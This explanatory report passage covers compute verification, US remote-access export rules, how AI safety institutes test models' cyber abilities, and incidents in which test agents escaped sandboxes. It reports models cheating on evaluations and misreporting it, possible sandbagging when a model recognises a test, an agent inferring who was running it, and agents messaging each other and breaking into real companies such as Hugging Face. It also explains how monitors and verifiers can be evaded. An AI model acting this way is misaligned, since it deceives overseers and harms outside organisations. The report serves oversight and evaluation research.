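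Rounding can have a larger effect on text. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and possibly everything it writes afterwards. A verifier who compared whole answers would therefore accuse honest operators. It is fairer to feed the logged answer to the rerun one word at a time and check whether the model would plausibly have chosen each next word. Rounding should cause only occasional disagreements, where the scores were nearly tied, whereas a different model should cause more frequent and larger ones.

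The verifier still has to decide how much disagreement to accept, and a dishonest operator can exploit that tolerance. For example, the operator might save money by running a slightly compressed copy of the declared model that stays within the tolerance. If operators instead fixed the order of every addition, which usually slows the computation, the verifier could demand an exact match, provided its own chips followed the same order and rounded the same way.

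### How many segments to check

The chance of picking at least one false segment follows the same formula as the random return of chips. If the operator has misreported 1% of segments and the verifier checks 300, the probability is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the log had 30,000 segments, checking 300 of them would mean repeating only 1% of the work. The number of segments in the log hardly affects the chance of detection, so 300 checks on a log of three million segments would still give about a 95% chance while repeating only 0.01% of the work.

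Smaller lies are harder to catch. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to bring that chance back to 95%. But the operator also gains less. In a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 0.1% is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, well below any threshold in current law.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the selection, that a false segment always fails and that an honest one always passes. If the rerun detects only half of the false segments it examines, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. If rounding makes 1% of honest segments fail, an honest operator will average three failures in 300, as many as an operator who falsified 1% of segments and whose false segments all failed the rerun. The verifier would have to rerun the failed segments under closer control before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking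 for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary pause of the cluster if the answers are unsatisfactory.

### When the cheat uses undeclared chips

Recomputation tests only work that appears in the log. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and the operator truthfully logs what 95,000 of them did and leaves out the rest. The verifier could rerun every segment in the log without finding a mistake. Over 90 days, the other 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

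The verifier therefore has to measure the site's total computing and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, and they would base the total on sensors. In this example, the error in the total has to be well under 5% for the secret job to be detectable. Larger sites need more precise measurements, because the same percentage error can hide more computing. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors and taps suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share. They expect that share to become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with less compute.

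A cheat could also put the chips in an undeclared building. RAND's paper and MIRI's report both favour tracking chips over looking for buildings, since an operator can disguise a data centre or spread the work over many small ones. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a verifier could start tracking chips at the factory and check the location and owner of a random sample until the chips are destroyed. It would need other means to trace chips already sold. Chips that cannot run without permission would help with future production but not with the existing stock.

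### How soon governments could rely on these methods

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about an early agreement. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. For instance, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other mechanisms in the report still need years of research. Until researchers make substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors, leaving only the methods that rely on people.

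Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work. The second view seems better founded, at least for a state that can choose a few loyal engineers and watch their families.

They also differ on hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips, whereas Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need new hardware. The two years have passed, and FlexHEG still had no working prototype in April 2026. But the estimate was of how long the work would take once somebody paid for it, so the lack of a prototype doesn't refute it.

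The reports reach somewhat different conclusions but share some of their reasoning. Scher and Thiergart relied partly on Baker's then-unpublished work for the argument that a data centre has too few unexplained chip-hours left to hide a violation.

### Identity checks for rented chips

Cloud companies rent out chips without necessarily knowing what their customers compute. They currently rely mainly on finding out who the customer is. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter *know-your-customer* checks for high-risk chip sales, and suggest that cloud providers could make similar checks on what their customers do. A seller would collect the buyer's registration number, owners, directors, facility addresses and intended use, then compare the names with US sanctions and export lists. Software can search company records for hidden links, but it will miss a front company that is not in its database.

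Independent auditors could check that sellers had done this properly. BIS would compare their reports with export licences and shipping records, which should reveal a large customer with no report. Auditors could also ask whether a customer's business fits its order. A small biology laboratory ordering thousands of chips would attract attention, but a front company posing as an AI start-up might not. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low.

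They give a medium rating to *provisioning audits*, which examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers. An auditor who could see who owned each account might notice one customer renting under several names. But the audit would measure only the amount of computing, so a drug company and a weapons laboratory with the same number of chips would look alike.

### The US rule on remote access

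NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a loophole in US export controls that let Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. A BIS rule meant to close this loophole took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

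"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for the same figure. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

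A customer could shorten that by renting 700 chips at each of ten sites. The rule addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the rule would count sites owned by ten unrelated companies if only the customer had connected them, or how any of those companies would find out about the connection.

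Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They cannot avoid the rule by not asking, because it defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead.

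The rule also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs permission before it starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS maintains that such arrangements were illegal before November. Its 2023 rule restricted chip exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this as covering chips whose computing power a Chinese company rents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) doubts that many companies understood the rule that way, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which could settle the question of authority for the future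 because, according to The Standard, it would give Commerce authority to regulate remote access.

Nvidia has set its own, looser limit. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A buyer with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, even though that is more than five times the government's threshold.

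Parts of the new rule depend on what customers compute as well as who they are. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. Jones Day says it requires a licence when the rented chips train models for companies in the restricted group. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. An identity check would not detect the change, so the data centre would have to monitor the retailer's traffic, rerun some of its work or ask to see its code.

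## How an evaluation institute tests a model

Governments rely on evaluation institutes to find out what a finished model can do. A cloud company can know who rents its chips, and a verifier can rerun a training job, without learning this. The institutes give models tasks and score the results. One of the best-documented tests is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK's AISI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten runs. In May, a newer *checkpoint* (a later saved version) of the same model finished it in six of ten. Producing these results took a series of engineering decisions, each of which affects what the results mean.

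### From a threat to a task

The work starts with a threat that worries officials, in this case a model that attacks organisations without a human hacker directing it. "Can it hack?" is too vague to test, so a security specialist has to narrow it to something like whether a model already inside a small company's network can take full control of it without help. Narrowing the question also limits what the results can show. The Last Ones starts when the attacker already has access, so it provides no evidence about whether a model could get in.

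Network engineers then build the environment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks, with a 32-step route built into it that leads from initial reconnaissance to complete control. The engineers have to test the whole route themselves, because a broken step would stop every model at the same place and look like a limit on the models' ability.

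AISI also uses shorter puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a long attack requires many steps in a row. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and only one try at each, it would finish about 19% of its runs (0.95³²). Real models can retry, so the calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows why AISI did not infer the result of a long attack from the short puzzles.

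### How long the task takes a person

A minister would learn little from a count of 32 steps, so AISI gives the length of the task in human time, about 20 hours for an expert. The best way to get such a figure is to recruit experts, give them the same environment and instructions as the model, and time them, which is the job of a baseline researcher. This is expensive for long tasks, and the 20-hour figure is an estimate. Even for its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed people on only a little over a third and asked experts to estimate the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

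With enough tasks of different lengths, a statistician can calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model would succeed with a chosen probability, usually 50% or 80%. The statistician plots the model's success rate against the time humans take to complete each task, fits a curve and finds where it crosses that probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on AISI's shorter tasks was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

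Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the method nearly stopped working. Only six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A curve needs some failures to show where success starts to fall, so the upper limits on these models' horizons are mostly guesswork. AISI leaves The Last Ones out of the calculation because the institute has only two such simulated networks.

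### The harness and Inspect

A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and sets its limits. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes its next command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Platform engineers build the harness and the sandbox, the closed environment where the commands run.

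AISI released its own software for this work, Inspect, as open source in 2024. It now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and AISI's *Inspect* documentation offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- The *dataset* holds the tasks, each with an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading.
- The *solver* gets from the input to a result. It may call the model once or run an agent that uses tools for hours.
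- The *scorer* compares the result with the target.

The opening example in AISI's *Inspect* guide uses short stories in which people move objects between rooms, each followed by a question such as where Hannah will look for her sweater. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer and then asks the model to criticise it. Since a correct answer can take many forms ("in the pantry", "she'd try the pantry first"), the scorer is another model. The program is about 20 lines long, and a tester can switch to another company's model by changing one option in the command that starts it.

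The Last Ones would fit the same structure. The dataset would contain one task, the briefing, the solver would be an agent with a command line inside the simulated network, and the scorer would record the furthest step reached. Inspect can also cap the tokens a run uses, require approval before a model uses a tool, let a person attempt the task in the model's place, and log every action for later review. The US institute, CAISI, also runs its agent tests in Inspect, which makes it easier for the two institutes to compare results.

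### Getting the model's best performance

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, so that a failure reflects the model's limits and not how the testers used it. Testers try different prompts, tools and settings until performance stops improving.

Small details of a test's setup can change a model's score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model's maths scores were 5–10% lower when the testers left out the developer's recommended prompt, a few lines asking for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Before running its own tests, CAISI reproduced some of the developer's published results to make sure it had installed the model correctly. For American models, it tested versions without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests, because a refusal would look like a failure. Their scores therefore describe what the models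 can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get from them.

The largest adjustment is often to the number of tokens the model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its short suite and 100 million per run on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks in the short suite under the 2.5 million cap, but solved it on every attempt without the cap. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, so its result of three out of ten may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve with the same checkpoint.

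A better harness can improve an agent's results without extra computing. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites an experiment in which adversaries improved an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed compute budget. But if testers improve the harness and raise the budget for every new model, they can no longer tell how much of the progress came from the model. For this reason, AISI keeps the low cap and a simple harness in its short suite and accepts that the scores will be too low. Officials need this fixed setup to measure how fast models are improving, but they need a better harness and a larger budget to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

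### Repeated runs and scoring

The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because its word choice is partly random and an early mistake can change the rest of the run. AISI therefore ran Mythos Preview ten times. An infrastructure engineer has to reset the network completely between runs and keep many copies running at once. Ten runs at the full budget use up to a billion tokens, so repetition is expensive. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

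The person who designs the scorer decides what counts as success. On The Last Ones, the strictest measure is whether a model finishes all 32 steps, and the average number of steps completed measures partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs finished, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from the three completed runs.

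The steps also differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of them rather than 16 doesn't mean a model is 38% better. Because the steps come in order, a model that gets stuck early isn't tested on the later ones.

### What ten runs can show

The three successes out of ten are a sample from all the runs that AISI could have made. A statistician can calculate a range of success rates that fit the sample reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, suits small samples. If *p* is the fraction of successes and *n* the number of runs, the 95% interval is:

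[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For three out of ten this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six out of ten it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The same formula applies to the other published results:

| Model in The Last Ones | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
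| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview in April, and GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best released model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap between 31% and 60%, so both could have the same true success rate. If they did, two sets of ten runs with nine successes between them would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The Last Ones alone therefore doesn't establish whether the newer checkpoint is better or the two are equal, though the first is more likely. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint on The Last Ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI also had evidence from its second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished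 in three of ten attempts and no model had finished before.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be chance. The intervals for one and seven out of ten also overlap, by less than a percentage point, but two equally capable models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time. The right approach is to test the difference directly. Picking the best of several models also makes its lead look somewhat larger than it is.

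None of these intervals accounts for the choice of network. Even a thousand runs of The Last Ones would measure only the success rate on that network, and another small company's network might suit the model better or worse. For its short suite, AISI accounts for the choice of tasks by recalculating the result 1,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of tasks and then of runs. That method needs many tasks, so two networks are too few for it.

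### Judging what the result means

Someone at the institute then has to write a conclusion that officials can act on. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because The Last Ones has no defenders, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

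*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares attacks on simulated networks with and without AI agents that watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Depending on the scenario, attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without these defenders and 0–55% of the time with them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI is adding them.

If the defending agents in a defended test improve as fast as the attacking ones, the attackers' score can stay level for years while both become far more capable. That score would accurately forecast the risk to a bank that keeps its AI defences up to date, but it would understate the risk to a school with an old server and no defender. An institute would therefore need to publish scores from both defended and undefended tests.

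### How a score goes wrong

The arithmetic above assumes that a pass means the model did the task and a fail means it did not. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, shows that this assumption can be far from true. The model has to fix 500 real bugs from public software projects, and hidden tests check each fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. Some tests were too narrow. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair using any other name would fail. Other tests were too broad and checked for repairs to faults that the instructions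 left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for models. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

Some models do have inside knowledge, because the problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its July assessment, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 89.6% on the benchmark. CAISI describes its score as the share of test cases passed, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 84%, but it is still a reason for suspicion.

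Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but the two errors may not cancel out. To guard against memorisation, institutes write their own tasks and keep them private. On the public test SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap was 34 percentage points on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs into other languages. Memorisation may partly explain why the gap was wider on PortBench, but translating a program is also a different skill.

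Models also cheat, which AISI defines as acting outside the task or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least sometimes in cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for the answer. AISI had misconfigured one task, making it impossible, and the model given that task tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside.

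To find such attempts, AISI had another model read the full record of each run. The researchers adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and measured how often it missed cheating that people had already found. It does miss some, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. When asked, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often doesn't mention the cheating. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the records. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its reviewers could have missed some.

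METR (2026), a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, could not get a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
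| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than a year of continuous work. METR regards none of the three results as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication.

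### When the model knows it is a test

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was being tested in. A model can recognise a test network from odd machine names, a missing history or a suspiciously convenient weakness. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had tried to prevent this.

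A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. In The Last Ones, sandbagging would make a dangerous model look harmless. Recognising the test could also raise a model's score, because a model that normally refuses to attack computers might agree if it has worked out that these ones aren't real. The score would then measure the model's ability fairly but would not reliably show what it would do on a real network.

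A model's recognising that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model can behave well for as long as it believes somebody is watching but can't finish 32 steps by pretending. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring worked. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release cannot settle whether such a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour or really did behave better.

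### AISI and CAISI

The two institutes use much of the same software but have different jobs. AISI's is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 models in its first two years. CAISI's is partly commercial and strategic. NIST (2026) lists its focus areas as helping AI spread through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. In June 2025, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the Commerce Secretary also told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. NIST adds that CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

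AISI's recent publications are mostly about what the most advanced models can do and how they behave, wherever the models come from. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, it published tests of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological research tools from limited information. CAISI's recent assessments are about Chinese models, and their main result is usually how far each one trails the most advanced American models.

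To calculate the gap, CAISI adapts a method from school examinations called *item response theory*. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

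The formula assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests, although its overall score was about 200 points lower.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that an agency with a mandate to promote American AI would pick tests that favoured American models. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had listed cost among the weaknesses of DeepSeek's earlier models.

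The size of the gap may depend on how many tokens the models are allowed to use. CAISI allowed between 500,000 and a million tokens (weighted by type) on its agent tests. AISI has found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a lead measured at a million tokens could be different at 100 million.

The institutes' estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability are close. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from February. Their latest joint assessment, published in July and updated in August, covers Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished one run in ten, which only one model in the world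 could do in April. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by the end of July, after which anyone with enough chips could run it.

### Can a test show that a model is safe?

The problem that Reuel and colleagues raised about negative results remains, because no number of failures proves that a model can't do something. Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs of The Last Ones, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten in a row about 35% of the time. Even the 28% upper limit in the table applies only to the checkpoint, harness, budget and network tested.

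In April, for example, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a network that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show such equipment was safe from the model, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower.

The institutes largely accept the criticism. AISI says that no single benchmark measures ability precisely, and it expected Mythos Preview to do better with more computing power. It replies that a failure can still be useful evidence if the testers tried hard enough and the task was easier than a real attack. In 2024 it published a template for an "inability" argument, a structured case that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. Tests on undefended networks suit this kind of argument. If a model has the best available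 harness, a large budget and many attempts, and still cannot take over an undefended network, it probably can't take over a defended one.

This reply is reasonable, but it works only while models fail. By July 2026, four released closed models and Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones. AISI can no longer make the inability argument for those models, and their success does not show how they would do against a real security team. Until AISI has harder networks, it can say that these models are dangerous to badly protected companies, but it has little evidence either way about better-protected ones.

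## Containing a model during a test

Harder and more realistic tests are more dangerous to run. An agent that attacks a simulated company needs tools, a network and credentials, and a mistake with any of them can let it attack a real company. In 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations during tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI.

Human attackers download software as they need it, so testers often let an agent install packages. The agent then needs a connection to a server that holds the software, and that server may itself be connected to the internet. The simulated network needs plausible company names and addresses, which can match real ones. The harness needs a key to call the model, and testers may plant passwords for the agent to find. If the agent can reach a real key, it can use anything that key gives access to.

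Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests in public versions of a model, so the test environment alone has to contain the model.

### The parts of a test environment

| Part | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Isolated machines | Code the agent runs cannot affect the host computer, other runs or the tester's own systems |
| Closed or filtered network | Traffic can go only to destinations the testers have approved |
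| Dummy targets | No target shares a name or address with a real one, and the task has a solution inside the test |
| Short-lived credentials | A key opens only what one run needs, and expires when the run ends |
| Logging | A complete record exists somewhere the agent cannot alter it |
| Live monitoring | An action outside the scope triggers a response before it does harm |
| Stop procedure | A person or program can end the run immediately, without asking permission |
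| Enforced scope | The network rules and the monitor apply the same limits as the written instructions |

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to provide several of these guarantees when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a default of no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. For example, a relay program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request.

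Testers must check this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. They should confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another one.

Anthropic wants a test's scope written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the agent has a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation. But an agent can ignore an instruction, so software has to enforce the same limit. Engineers could keep the list of permitted machines in one file and generate the prompt, the network filter and the monitor's rules from it, so that all three always match.

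Hacking tests are unusually difficult to monitor. Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI companies, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most security software looks for attacks, and in these tests the agent is supposed to attack. Anthropic's first review of its own tests found six harmful runs among 141,006. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would have produced about 1,410 false alarms. It is easier for a monitor to check an attack's target than to judge whether an action is hostile, provided the monitor has been given the test's scope.

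### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, except that they could install software through an internal package service. Many runs shared that service, which had its own internet access, so it indirectly connected the agents to one another and to the outside world.

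OpenAI had early signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed.

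Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers about a week later. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, when they asked it to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

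OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, after it knew about the breach.

The choice of tasks made the incident worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to either report that a task is impossible or stop safely.

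OpenAI has also built stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, so that a model should not be able to get out through a single compromised service. It now requires staff to monitor models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

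### Irregular and its customers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests in Irregular's environment. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

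The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed either. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complains in a letter that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The complaint looks stronger because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

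Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. By the end of August, it had restarted them with a live monitor. When a model attempts to probe or leave the environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers could resume once they had adopted the new practices.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. It later blamed the models as well, for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Relying on the newer models to recognise a real target and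 stop would still be a large risk.

Three other companies had trouble in Irregular's tests:

- On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI that models had reached the internet in a test meant to be closed, and that one had broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) says that the fictional target's name matched the site's.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered another company's systems and changed them, according to unnamed sources in Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the breach in August and attributed it to Irregular's misconfiguration.
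- Google's Gemini entered three companies in May. Willison (2026) relays that Google confirmed this in September, about four months later.

Irregular traces the problem to one evaluation scenario, in which its engineers chose a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain. But Anthropic's first three incidents happened in three different scenarios, so the open connection seems to have been a wider problem than the name. Irregular has disabled the affected evaluation and is expanding human review of what models do. It also plans to recheck names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

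Irregular counted incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But a test before a model's release involves thousands of simulations, typically completed in two or three days. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. Several developers also relied on the same contractor, so its mistake affected all of them.

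### AISI's open connection

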